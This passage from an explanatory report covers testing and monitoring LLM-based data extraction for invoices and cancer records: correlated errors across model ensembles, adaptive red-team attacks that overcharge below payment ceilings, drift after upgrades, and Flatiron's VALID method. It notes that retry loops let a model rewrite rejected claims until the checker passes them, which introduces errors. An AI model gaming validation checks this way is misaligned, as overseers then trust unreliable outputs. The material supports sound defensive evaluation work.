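Adding more language models has the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli calculates how many independent models the group is worth from the number of models *k* and the average correlation between their errors φ:

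effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent models.

Kohli's test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so models extracting an invoice total would probably all get it wrong much less often. But using better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more when models are accurate or come from the same developer.

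Mixing different kinds of check seems to work better than using only one kind. In the access control study, the most common extraction error left the model with no rule to judge, but simple rule checks could find it. The evidence for mixing models is weaker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest other model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer.

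A buyer can measure how often the checks miss the same errors by running every check on every planted error, even after one check has caught it. If three checks each miss 20 of 200 errors, and their misses are independent, then on average 0.2 errors will pass all three. If ten pass, the buyer should look at what those ten have in common and find a record that would expose them.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

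Testing a filter against a fixed set of attacks isn't enough. Ma and colleagues' results show that a filter can stop all of them and still fail once the attacker adapts.

The buyer should therefore give testers what an attacker could plausibly obtain, such as the supplier's past invoices, a copy of the extraction software and the result of each attempt. It is also prudent to tell the testers the limits, because a former employee might know them. The testers then get a fixed number of days to take as much money as they can from a copy of the system that cannot make real payments.

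The success rate alone is a poor score. Suppose testers try to overcharge on an order worth €4,800, with and without the supplier's ceiling of €7,613:

| Setup | Attempts that succeed | Loss per success | Average loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 5% | €50,000 | €2,500 |
| Ceiling of €7,613 | 40% | €2,813 | €1,125 |

Testers succeed eight times as often with the ceiling because they aim for a smaller amount, but they take less than half as much money per attempt.

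Attackers can also repeat what works. An attack with a 5% chance of success will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time, unless the failures alert someone. The supplier who adds €1,100 to every bill takes €26,400 over 24 bills, or €9,900 if the running-total check stops the overcharging after the ninth. The most useful score is therefore the total loss from the testers' best attack before anyone notices it. An average over all attacks would include many that a real attacker would abandon.

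The buyer should run legitimate invoices through the checks at the same settings and report how many are held, since a system that holds every invoice would stop every attack but also block legitimate payments.

### When the model or the documents change

A test result describes one version of the system, and a new model can make different errors even if it makes fewer. *FormaFin* (2026) turns contract clauses about debt into formulas and uses them to check a model's answers. It reports that the formulas caught 98.0–99.7% of the errors from open models but only 95.6% of those from a more accurate proprietary model.

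Suppose an upgrade cuts the number of errors from 200 to 50, but the checks now catch 95.6% of them instead of 99%. About two errors escape in both cases, so the buyer has fewer errors to correct but loses about as much money.

Răduță and colleagues recommend testing each change first on a fixed set of documents with known answers, then on a small share of live traffic, such as 10%. The fixed set in their invented example has 50 cases, which is too few for payments because a version that gets 2% of documents wrong has a 36% chance of getting all 50 right. In the live trial, if the buyer judges the new version by how many values pass the checks, a version whose errors pass more easily will look better.

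Running both versions on the same invoices avoids part of this problem. A person then checks only the values where the two versions differ, which should be a small share. Errors that both versions make will still go unnoticed.

New document layouts can cause failures that barely change the overall failure rate. If a supplier that sends 1% of all invoices renames "Total" as "Amount payable", the label check may fail on all its invoices, while the overall failure rate rises only from 3% to about 4%. The buyer should therefore track failures by supplier and by field.

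It also helps to track statistics on the extracted values, such as the median total and the share of empty fields. A growing number of invoices just below a limit may mean that someone has discovered the limit.

Audits can reveal changes that no alarm was designed to detect. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes an audit that checked extracted health records in several waves, using earlier waves to decide which patients to check next. The audit found that the extraction software wrongly expected every visit to include vital signs. Auditing in waves also leaves some of the budget for later, when the data may have changed.

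### Pass rates that are too good

Too few failures can be as worrying as too many, but most alarms react only to too many. If 3% of 1,000 weekly invoices normally fail the sum check, the number of failures will vary by chance between about 14 and 46 in almost every week. A week with no failures probably means something has broken. The check may have crashed and let everything through, someone may have loosened the tolerance, or a new model may have started calculating the total instead of reading it.

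Retry loops can also raise the pass rate without making the values more accurate. In the cardiology study, a model rewrote rejected claims up to three times. After the rewriting, the checker rejected nothing in 85–95% of cases, depending on the setup. But of the 49 real errors that the audit found in the final answers, 17 came from the rewriting. Some of the original claims were correct, and the checker had wrongly rejected them.

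The buyer can tell a better model from a broken check by running a few known-bad test invoices every day. If one passes, the software should stop accepting values until someone finds out why.

### How Flatiron tests extracted cancer data

Flatiron Health, a US company that compiles research data from cancer patients' records, has published its method for testing values that language models extract. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, call it VALID. It has three parts:

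| Part | What Flatiron does | Nearest equivalent for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each variable | Compares extracted values with those that human experts took from the records | Auditing a sample |
| Verification checks | Looks for values that conflict or are medically implausible | Sums, date order and limits |
| Replication | Tests whether the dataset reproduces known results | Comparing payments with outside evidence |

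Cohen (2025), an oncologist at Flatiron, explains in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* why the company checks more than the accuracy of single variables. A date that is wrong by only a few days can put a patient's diagnosis and treatment in the wrong order, and the verification checks look for such contradictions.

A dataset can pass both these parts and still give a wrong answer to a particular question. For example, a researcher may want to know how long patients survive on one oral drug. The model may identify oral drugs accurately on average but do badly on that one, or small errors in several variables may add up. Flatiron therefore repeats analyses whose results are already known and compares the answers. Estevez and colleagues also break down accuracy by demographic group, since a good average can hide poor accuracy for some patients.

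The quality of the human answers limits how much the first part can prove. When Flatiron applied the method to British prostate cancer records, two people extracted the data for each of 587 patients, according to *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model*. Their disagreements can show how accurate human answers are.

Cohen writes that Flatiron no longer releases machine-extracted datasets without this testing. The account comes from a company with an interest in showing that its data are reliable, and it gives no error rates. The method also does not address deliberate manipulation, which is less of a concern in patient records than in invoices.

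Replication works better for research than for payments, where errors don't cancel out. A buyer without a purchase order could still use the idea to look for the raised price. If the invoice lists 100 boxes, the higher bill works out at about €49 a box before tax. If earlier invoices show €40 for the same box, the buyer would have a reason to ask about the increase.
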